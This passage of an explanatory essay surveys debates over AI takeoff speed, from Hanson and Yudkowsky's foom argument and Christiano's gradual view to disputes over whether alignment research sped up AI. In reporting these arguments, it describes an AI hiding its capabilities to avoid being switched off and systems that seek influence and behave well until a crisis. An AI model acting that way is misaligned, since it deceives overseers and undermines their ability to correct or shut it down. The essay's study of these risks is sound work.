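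The two groups also disagreed about how far AI could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They thought luck limits performance at such tasks, and that skilled teams with simple tools are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replied that people keep beating what once looked like the limit, as when researchers identified "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts. Narayanan and Kapoor said this missed their point, because they had never claimed that human skill was fixed.

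The prediction about persuasion has fared badly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money away isn't necessarily against one's interests, so the prediction could still be right as worded, but trained people were evidently not close to the limit of persuasiveness.

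### Who has to adopt it?

The AI Futures Project's best reply is that electrification required thousands of factory owners to rebuild their factories, while the scenario in "AI 2027" mostly requires AI companies, the government and the military to use AI quickly. An AI company already knows how to use AI, faces little regulation and can reorganise without waiting for anyone else.

Even cautious professions can adopt AI quickly when individuals don't need permission. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project agreed that hospitals still had no good tool of this kind, but cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions. Those doctors had mostly bypassed their institutions.

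The reply works well against the argument from slow diffusion. Even if most of the economy took until 2060 to adapt, one company could have automated its own research decades earlier. The rapid rise in Anthropic's automation ratings during 2026 partly supports the reply, though the company's bottleneck in code review is roughly what one would expect from the history of factories.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because a slow start doesn't establish that later effects will also be gradual.

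Narayanan and Kapoor say their case never depended on slow progress in the laboratory. They think self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to find ways around those obstacles, for example by helping to cut red tape. So the argument from history depends on what AI will be able to do.

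The two teams made this clearer in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it wouldn't be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They expect it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed.

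The history of electricity shows how long organisations take to change, but it can't settle the dispute over an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion would involve AI designing better AI, and dynamos could not design better dynamos.

In the joint statement, both teams also predicted that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. A year later, the AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines and no longer stood by the first forecast. The second already looks too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months, during a wave of results from AI.

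Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis too. In September 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026 Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. By November they were founding a research organisation, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) lists measuring progress towards self-improvement first on the organisation's agenda. They still expect slow human and organisational change to hold back AI's effects, and they think many people on both sides ignore this, including some of the industry's fiercest critics.

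### Which history?

The economist Robin Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he described long periods of steady growth separated by two abrupt accelerations. When people lived by hunting, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming it doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times as fast at the first change and 60 times as fast at the second. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

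Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause of such a change. His argument is a useful corrective because electricity, cars and the internet all belong to the industrial period. Someone who studies only these will find that even great inventions leave growth at about its usual pace. A medieval observer could have drawn the same conclusion from windmills and the printing press.

But two changes aren't many to generalise from, and the figures for prehistory are rough guesses based largely on population. Farming also took thousands of years to spread, so the history of growth includes plenty of slow diffusion. Hanson was describing a whole economy speeding up, and he had argued against Yudkowsky that one project was unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. His account makes a sharp acceleration seem less outlandish, but it doesn't show that AI will cause one.

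### Sixty years without an explosion

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He also made several more specific claims in November 2025, and a year later some have held up better than others.

No AI has yet shown sustained self-improvement without people. El Louadi also wrote that no leading model had invented a new kind of architecture (the basic design of a neural network), and nothing in the public record clearly contradicts him. But he thought people controlled every stage of the work, and this was already less true by the following summer, when a team of Anthropic's agents designed all the experiments in a safety project.

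His claim that progress showed no "inflection point" has held up worst. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, and whatever its cause, progress does seem to have accelerated.

El Louadi's own graph couldn't have shown such a bend. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute, using a standard formula for how much models improve with more of it, so the line stays straight however much AI contributes to better methods. His second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already close to that, so gains would have shrunk even if the models were improving faster than ever.

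Sixty years without an intelligence explosion tell us little about I. J. Good's inference. He predicted what would happen once machines were better than people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time they were very bad at it. The absence of an explosion does count against the dates he predicted.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, doubts the idea for a more general reason. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026), he argues that almost all improvement levels off. His example is a web browser, which could be made ten times faster, and then ten times faster again, but still couldn't fetch a page before the user asks for it. This is correct, but nearly everyone who models an explosion agrees that there is a limit. They disagree about how far away it is.

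### Does it matter where the concept came from?

The philosopher Stephen Cave argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) that people have long used the concept of intelligence to justify domination. Men claimed to be more intelligent than women, colonisers claimed to be more intelligent than the people they colonised, and both groups used this claim to justify their rule. Cave thinks this history still shapes how people imagine AI. People whose culture has treated intelligence as grounds for ruling others will readily expect a more intelligent machine to rule them.

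In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres make the broader accusation that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. One link is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements that Gebru and Torres consider closely related. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

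*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) focuses less on the history of the word "intelligence" than on how it is used now. It calls intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar home and make coffee, whereas some researchers exclude physical tasks. A system could therefore be an AGI by one of these definitions and fall far short by another.

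Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also review the criticism of *g*, the single factor that some psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between scores doesn't show that one underlying ability causes it, since other arrangements of causes would produce the same pattern. They expect the same problem when researchers look for a general factor in the scores of AI models.

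None of this history refutes a prediction by itself. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and developed the statistical idea of correlation. The usual measure of correlation is named after his student Karl Pearson, who was also a eugenicist. Statisticians, including those who study racial discrimination, still use it because its accuracy doesn't depend on why Pearson wanted it. Gebru and Torres seem to recognise this, because they also make a good argument that doesn't rely on history. They say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with a defined purpose.

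A concept's history can still weaken the evidence for a prediction. Suppose someone's main reason for believing that superintelligent machines would take over is that it seems obvious that the clever dominate the less clever. If Cave is right, this seems obvious partly because powerful people spent centuries repeating it. Its seeming obvious is then weak evidence, and the person would need a separate reason to expect a takeover.

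One way to check is to state the prediction without the word "intelligence". "Once AI systems can do AI research better and more cheaply than people, AI research will speed up" doesn't use the word or rank minds on a scale. This prediction may be false, but Cave's history isn't relevant to it. The growth models don't need the word either, because they measure research output. Chalmers's comparison, in which the most advanced machines would stand to us as we stand to mice, is harder to rephrase. It assumes a single scale from mice through people to machines, and that those higher up control those below.

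The AI Futures Project has a good answer to the claim that there is no single scale of intelligence. It cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because nobody has agreed whether "larger" refers to height, weight or volume. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. A vague comparison can therefore be clear in extreme cases, but this doesn't show that AI will become an extreme case. So far, AI does some things far better than any person and fails unpredictably at others.

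Academic writing on existential risk often treats AI as more humanlike than it needs to. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that many linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. Few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. The criticism applies to those papers, but less to the classic argument, which doesn't depend on machines being conscious. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases and left out books and blogs, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky did much of their work.

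### Who gains from talk of superintelligence?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that predictions of superintelligence are a way of gaining power. O'Sullivan writes that company leaders warn that AI could end humanity, then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. If everything is at stake, public debate looks like a luxury and ordinary regulation looks trivial. Meanwhile, software times the movements of warehouse workers, and moderators in poor countries look at violent images all day to train filters.

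The argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, because even a sincere warning can raise a company's value and make its founders seem indispensable. O'Sullivan also thinks the warnings have changed policy. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and to Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which focused on extreme risks.

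Politicians can use the vocabulary in the same way. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that people should call advanced AI "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. Sinha (2026) cites the speech in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* to argue that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. Trump was using the word to encourage a race, which Bostrom did not intend.

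O'Sullivan's own history contains some errors. He credits John von Neumann with Good's idea of machines that improve their own design. He also describes the orthogonality thesis as the view that intelligence and moral values are independent, which is the misreading Cooper complained about. These errors don't affect his argument about who benefits today.

The idea of runaway machines grew up outside the AI industry, and companies found a use for it later. In 2009 the main professional association for AI researchers published the findings of a panel on the long-term future of AI, led by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. It suggested explaining to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, and it set up a separate group to study nearer problems. The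 people who built AI at that time evidently thought that talk of runaway machines was bad for them.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk crowd out other concerns about AI. In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

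This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is weaker evidence about governments and universities. Ministers have limited time and research councils have limited budgets, so an institute for extreme risks may well take funding from another institute. But O'Sullivan's examples don't show that this happened. He notes that the executive order covered civil rights and labour, and that the European Union's AI Act also regulates present harms. To make the case, someone would have to show that these laws would have been tougher on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

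Campaigning on one concern about AI sometimes advances another. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, announced a coalition of the political left, the right and religious groups. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for labels on AI-generated content and for criminal liability when a technology executive's products cause serious harm. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have attacked the institute for trying to slow innovation.

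Many of the people who take superintelligence most seriously want companies to stop building it. Yudkowsky and Soares do, and Kaplan wrote his article in reply to Andrea Miotti, who had called for an international treaty to ban it. A company that wanted to profit from fear of superintelligence would have to hope that politicians believed the warning but ignored the calls to stop. That is possible, and O'Sullivan could say it describes the past few years quite well. But the fault then lies with those who ignored the calls, and a critic of the industry would have some reason to side with Miotti.

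The rival phrase, "AI as normal technology", also has problems. Narayanan and Kapoor found that readers took "normal" to mean mundane, and wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, admired the phrase as a potential catchphrase but expected people to misinterpret it. Other critics of AI reject it outright. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to people who work in education, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal. Many people in that field are still deciding whether to allow AI in their classrooms.

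## How did disagreement about the explosion divide AI safety researchers?

Most of these critics were outside AI safety research, but the researchers also disagreed among themselves about the intelligence explosion. What they should work on depended partly on how quickly AI would improve. If an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, someone would need a complete theory of how to make it safe before building it, but if AI improved over many years, researchers could learn from weaker systems first.

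### One project or a whole economy

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in 2008 on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours a single AI would become far more capable than anything else in the world.

Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would break with history because earlier improvers had hardly ever improved themselves. Evolution designed animals, but animals rarely changed how evolution worked. People invented science, but they still do it with much the same brains as the first farmers. A self-improving AI would redesign the thinking it used to make improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the bond has paid $30 after three years, but if the owner keeps using the interest to buy more bonds, the payments grow exponentially. He thought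 the comparison showed why past trends were a poor guide, though he didn't think an equation this simple could describe a real AI.

Hanson (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, summarised Yudkowsky's argument and asked him whether the summary was right. Hanson agreed that smarter machines could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he found it hard to believe that one small team's machine could get far ahead of everyone else within days.

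The speed matters so much because it determines how much a lead helps. Suppose one team is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition to superintelligence takes a week, the rival has no time to respond. If it takes ten years, the rival reaches each stage a year later, and much of what the leader knows will have leaked by then.

Hanson illustrated this with brain emulations, which are computer copies of human minds. He expected dozens of groups to try making one once less than a billion dollars would buy a 1% chance of success. He thought the winner might make trillions but couldn't take over the world, because its competitors would be only about a year behind. Carl Shulman, another participant, objected that the winner could copy a few like-minded experts millions of times, which would give it a workforce with exactly the same aims. This objection is good because it doesn't require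 the emulations to improve themselves.

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson repeated his complaint on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asked how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which was already trying hard. He thought intelligence was a collection of thousands of separate skills, with no single place to improve it. He said someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have made a similar mistake, picturing a blacksmith who forged an industry and threatened the town with it.

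Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what to do mostly because they disagreed about takeoff. Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. Hanson told him that planning for your AI to take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war, and that if takeover was harder than Yudkowsky thought, announcing such a plan could start a serious conflict. Yudkowsky replied that his project had yet to stab anyone. But Hanson also said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions.

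Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson later said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom at the time looked like previous ones, which now looks badly wrong. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning became general much earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson.

### A funder changes his mind

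The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But it didn't recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI).

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that plans routes better than most people but leaves the driving to them. If advanced AI could work like this, perhaps nobody would need to build an agent, which acts on the world in pursuit of a goal. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about its past competence, or ones it hadn't answered clearly in writing.

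Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that Yudkowsky's next task was to describe open problems in "Friendly AI" as quickly as possible. Karnofsky asked what Paul Christiano was working on. Christiano, who later led the turn away from this kind of work, was developing some mathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He dropped this assumption after getting to know more of these experts and seeing how they received Bostrom's book. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy, which he was by then running, would make a larger "bet" on AI risk that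 year than on any of its other causes.

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, about twice what it had given MIRI by July 2022. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky was later asked whether he regretted the grant. The reasons he gave for changing his mind were about what experts believed and had little to do with the speed of takeoff. So one of the most important funding decisions in the field's history doesn't seem to have depended much on beliefs about an intelligence explosion.

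### Christiano's gradual version

Christiano gave the field a way to take AI risk seriously without expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, wrote a history of the period, *What just happened?* (2026). It describes Christiano's public writing as the main source of the arguments that changed researchers' minds.

Christiano asked researchers to prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning powerful AI built without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Some people thought nobody could do useful safety work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. Others, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align, so researchers needed a much deeper theory of intelligence first. Christiano disagreed with both groups, and his approach became known as prosaic alignment.

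In 2018 Christiano added a testable forecast about takeoff. He predicted that the world economy would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the economy now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Christiano would be right if growth averaged 19% a year from 2030 to 2034 and output then doubled in 2035, but wrong if growth stayed at 3% until that doubling.

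This was the "slow" takeoff, although economists would find growth of 19% a year astonishing. Many people would call it an intelligence explosion too. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly in thinking that people would see the explosion coming.

He reasoned that if someone can build an impressive machine now, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a bit earlier, and it would still have been worth having. The weaker systems of today are then early versions of the dangerous ones, which makes them worth studying. Around 2018, three people were working on ways for humans to supervise AI at tasks too hard for humans to check directly:

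- Christiano proposed combining many AIs that imitate people into a more capable whole.
- Geoffrey Irving proposed having AIs argue with one another in front of a human judge.
- Jan Leike proposed using AIs to help people evaluate other AIs.

In practice, all three spent much of their time on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. MIRI's researchers, meanwhile, were asking what they would still be unable to solve even if the problem were far simpler, which is a sensible question for someone who expects only one try.

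In his 2019 post "What failure looks like", Christiano described how AI could lead to disaster without a sudden takeover. In one version, AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. Companies and governments use it to raise profits and lower reported crime, but these numbers gradually stop reflecting what people wanted them to measure. The numbers still look good while people lose control over where society is going. In the other version, training produces some systems that seek influence because it helps them score well. They behave well until a crisis, such as a war, when many of them fail people at once.

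### Does the case need an explosion?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, questioned the "brain in a box" scenario in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). In this scenario, one system becomes far more capable than people while the rest of the world stays much as it is today. He found it more plausible that AI would learn human tasks bit by bit, so that by the time one system could do everything a person can, other systems would already do most of those things better.

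People would then have some warning. If there were a basic problem with making AI do what its designers want, less important systems would probably have gone wrong first, without destroying the world. Garfinkel admitted that people can see a problem coming and still fail to solve it, as with climate change. But he thought they were much better off than if they had woken up one day to find the climate completely different.

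In 2020, the best-developed case for AI risk relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities that Garfinkel doubted. He found some of the newer arguments, which assumed gradual progress, more plausible than Bostrom's, but they amounted to a couple of blog posts from the past year. He still wanted the field to grow, but he wasn't comfortable with millions of dollars and many people's careers depending on so little written argument. Carlsmith's six-step argument, published in 2021, did a lot to fill this gap.

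In 2025 Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and several colleagues took the gradual case further in a paper on "gradual disempowerment". They argued that people could lose influence without any AI seizing power or plotting against them. In their view, governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to act on what people want, and people will have less power to object. People could also lose influence over culture as AI produces more of it.

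The case for AI risk doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, Shah argues that people took over the gorillas' habitats by being more intelligent, that AI could become more intelligent than people, and that nobody yet has a sound technical reason to expect this to go well for us.

But anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an explosion has to explain why people would let it happen when they had years to prevent it. In the classic argument, they run out of time. Christiano answers that the numbers people watch will look good. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each step benefits whoever takes it, so nobody wants to be the one to stop. Both answers are claims about politics and economics, where people have often noticed slow problems and coped with them, if imperfectly. The early steps of the gradual argument are therefore easier to believe than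 those of the classic one, but it is harder to show that they lead to permanent disaster.

### Yudkowsky against Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff in late 2021. Yudkowsky first argued that progress can be smooth on some graph and still surprise everyone. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes everything.

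He also doubted that economic growth would give any warning. He thought regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after a much more dangerous AI existed, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its capabilities. These are fair criticisms of Christiano's test, because either problem could make the test count against his view even if AI improved gradually.

Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly four times as many neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Yudkowsky thought AI could make a similar jump. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their skill with technology, so large and easy improvements were left over, whereas AI companies try hard to make their systems useful and would already have found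 such improvements. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared chimpanzees to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and can go from selling almost nothing to selling millions overnight only because it had neglected sales before. He came away thinking the example deserved little weight.

Christiano said that before any AI was great at self-improvement, "there will be AI that is mediocre at self-improvement". That describes 2026 fairly well, since AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic but is still poor at inventing new methods.

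Alexander also explained what each forecast means for researchers. If takeoff is sudden, the theory has to be ready beforehand, and the first team to get there may decide the outcome. If it is gradual, many companies and governments will shape the outcome, so it makes sense to spend more effort on policy and less on getting every technical detail right in advance. The advice is logical, but Yudkowsky soon stopped following it. Although he still thought a sudden takeoff was likely, he began calling on governments to stop AI development because he no longer expected anyone to finish the theory in time.

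### Orthodox and Reform

Scott Aaronson named the two sides in November 2022, about half a year after he began working on safety at OpenAI. People often called AI alignment a religion, and in *Reform AI Alignment* he joked that if so, it was now large enough to have a Reform branch as well as the Orthodox one of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He counted himself as Reform and listed eight differences between the branches.

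| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What decides the future | A few elite engineers | AI along with wars, politics and everything else |
| 2. The public | Mostly can't understand the issue | Must be won over |
| 3. Main worry | An AI that deceives people and has its own goals | Equally, bad people using AI |
| 4. Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to test ideas |
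| 5. Takeoff | Hours or days | A slow trainwreck, visible decades ahead |
| 6. One drastic act to stop dangerous AI | May be necessary | May cause the disaster |
| 7. Mainstream science | Too slow | Needed as an ally |
| 8. What intelligence alone can do | Take over the world | Little without power supplies and human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked at OpenAI around this time and later led "AI 2027", replied from the Orthodox side. He thought the first four points were lopsided but basically right, and that the last four misdescribed his position. He said that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned takeoff times like six months, and that he himself expected takeoff to last a few months to a few years. In response to the seventh point, he said the Orthodox would love mainstream scientists to join them.

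Only the fifth difference is directly about takeoff, and people can mix positions on the others. One reader who went through the list agreed with Reform on five points and with the Orthodox on two. Another complained that the labels divided groups that mostly agreed. The second difference hasn't lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares have since written a book for the general public, and few people in the field now work harder to win the public over.

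### Did alignment research speed up AI?

In 2026 Ngo published two long posts about what had gone wrong in AI safety. He argued that the field had planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do) but had mostly achieved the opposite.

Ngo gives Christiano credit for his forecasts, saying that takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky originally predicted and that AI has come close to human level without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. Both points seem right so far. No AI has gone from obscurity to dominance within a week, and companies have been selling increasingly capable models for years. But the world economy hasn't yet doubled in four years, or in one, so Christiano's test remains unresolved, and a sudden jump could still happen at the end of takeoff.

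Ngo objects to how people used these ideas. He argues that once researchers had accepted that safety work needed realistic systems, they could justify building almost anything as safety work. He calls this "pragmatic alignment" and traces it through three companies.

When Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI struggled to get language models to follow instructions, they decided to make the models stronger. Dario Amodei, who led the scaling up of GPT-2 and GPT-3, argued that alignment research needed better models. RLHF then made the models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. Several safety researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, partly because they thought this would make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct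 predecessor of ChatGPT. Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Amodei left to found Anthropic, whose first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

This history also supports Hanson's prediction that know-how would leak. Three companies built similar chatbots within a short time, partly because a few people had moved between them.

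Ngo's evidence is less conclusive about how much difference the safety researchers made. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model had been trained on the testers' preferences, so the comparison probably makes it look better than it was. Ngo also understands that Christiano privately opposed scaling up the models. After readers gave him new evidence, Ngo withdrew a criticism of Amodei. He still objects that people produced something different from what they said they wanted, and that hardly anyone held them to account, but he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

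One of the arguments Ngo attacks comes from beliefs about takeoff. An "overhang" is unused potential, such as idle chips or known tricks that nobody has applied. If it builds up, AI may improve abruptly when someone uses it. Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF would slow progress now but lead to "faster and more abrupt change later". Someone who fears sudden jumps therefore has a reason to speed AI up today. Ngo replies that if AI contributes more and more to its own development, as Christiano himself argued, then early progress compounds. And if software might improve explosively on existing chips, as the growth models suggest, using up the overhang early brings the explosion closer. Ngo's case is stronger, at least as a criticism of how freely people used the overhang argument. They could always name another bottleneck that would limit progress later, and then someone else in the field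 would start working to remove it.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that Ngo's first post had been too lenient on MIRI. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding that plan.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and, as far as he could find, hadn't clearly retracted it until much later. He also said that Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, had told him MIRI was recruiting people for a serious attempt at human-level AI. He added that by 2016 MIRI was aiming for a more limited AI, which would do some task that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous one. The evidence for 2016 is therefore one person's recollection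 and the lack of a retraction, which is suggestive at best. The conversation from 2013 doesn't help, because mathematics and lists of open problems would fit either account. But Ngo partly accepted the point in his second post, where he wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had tried to justify building such an AI itself.

He also argued that MIRI's plan at least failed safely. Its first step was to work out a theory, and because MIRI never did, it never built anything dangerous. He is right about the outcome, but that doesn't show that MIRI's judgement about strategy was any better.

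Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the whole history, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak. In that case, researchers who cared equally about both would still have made more progress on capabilities. Telling the world that advanced AI was important would also have inspired some people to race to build it. The commenter wasn't convinced that any realistic alternative would have worked out better.

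The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI at tasks that people struggle to check, argued that many of the faults that make an AI a bad product are alignment failures, so almost any progress on alignment will make AI easier to sell. Evidence that alignment research helped companies therefore doesn't show that it did harm. That also depends on how today's AIs would behave without the research, and they could be much worse. He admitted that he had followed much the same policy as Christiano and should change course if it had really made things worse. Ngo answered that nobody can make such comparisons reliably. If so, nobody can use them to show that the research did more harm than good.

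### How much did beliefs about takeoff matter?

Disagreements about the intelligence explosion had a large effect on AI safety researchers' research, but less on where they chose to work. Some people with similar forecasts ended up doing different things.

| | Expected takeoff | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Gradual, across the economy | Forecasting a society of brain emulations |
| Yudkowsky, in the 2010s | Sudden, in one project | Theory of how to design a safe AI |
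| Christiano | Probably gradual | Ways to supervise AI, tested on current models |
| Kokotajlo | A few months to a few years | Governance at OpenAI, then forecasts and public warnings |
| Ngo, in 2026 | Gradual so far, and no runaway from software alone | Theory of agents, to help align neural networks |

Ngo agrees with Christiano about takeoff but favours research much closer to MIRI's. He thinks companies may build AI without understanding intelligence, but that people will need that understanding to make the AI safe. This view does not fit easily into Christiano's choice between prosaic AI and a deeper theory. Researchers' views on whether today's methods can produce a safe AI without new theory are therefore separate from their views on how fast AI will improve, and seem to explain their choice of research at least as well.

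Neither question explains why so many people who feared AI went to work for the companies building it. Money and prestige are the obvious explanations. Ngo writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once downvoted a post criticising the field's silence about AI companies because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. People don't usually invent admissions like these, but they are evidence of only one person's motives.

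Kulveit, replying to Ngo, described the disadvantages of restraint. In early 2023 his research group in Prague noticed that language models would do better if they had somewhere to write out their thoughts, but it kept this to itself and went on with theory. The group got no credit, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thought few people knowingly trade safety for a salary. More often, he wrote, their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful.

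If he is right, people's beliefs about takeoff may sometimes result from where they work, as well as influence where they choose to work. That could easily be true of the overhang argument, which was convenient for anyone who already wanted to build larger models. But employment can't fully explain gradualism, since Hanson was defending it in 2008, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Employers don't explain everything either. Aaronson and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI and took opposite sides over the labels. Christiano and Amodei worked there together, and both expected methods like today's to lead to powerful AI, but by Ngo's account they disagreed about whether to scale the models up. Ngo attributes much of what happened to temperament, especially a reluctance to criticise powerful people. He may be right, but temperament is hard to measure, and one could use it to explain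 almost any decision after the fact.

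## Where do the divisions run now, and is "schism" the right word?

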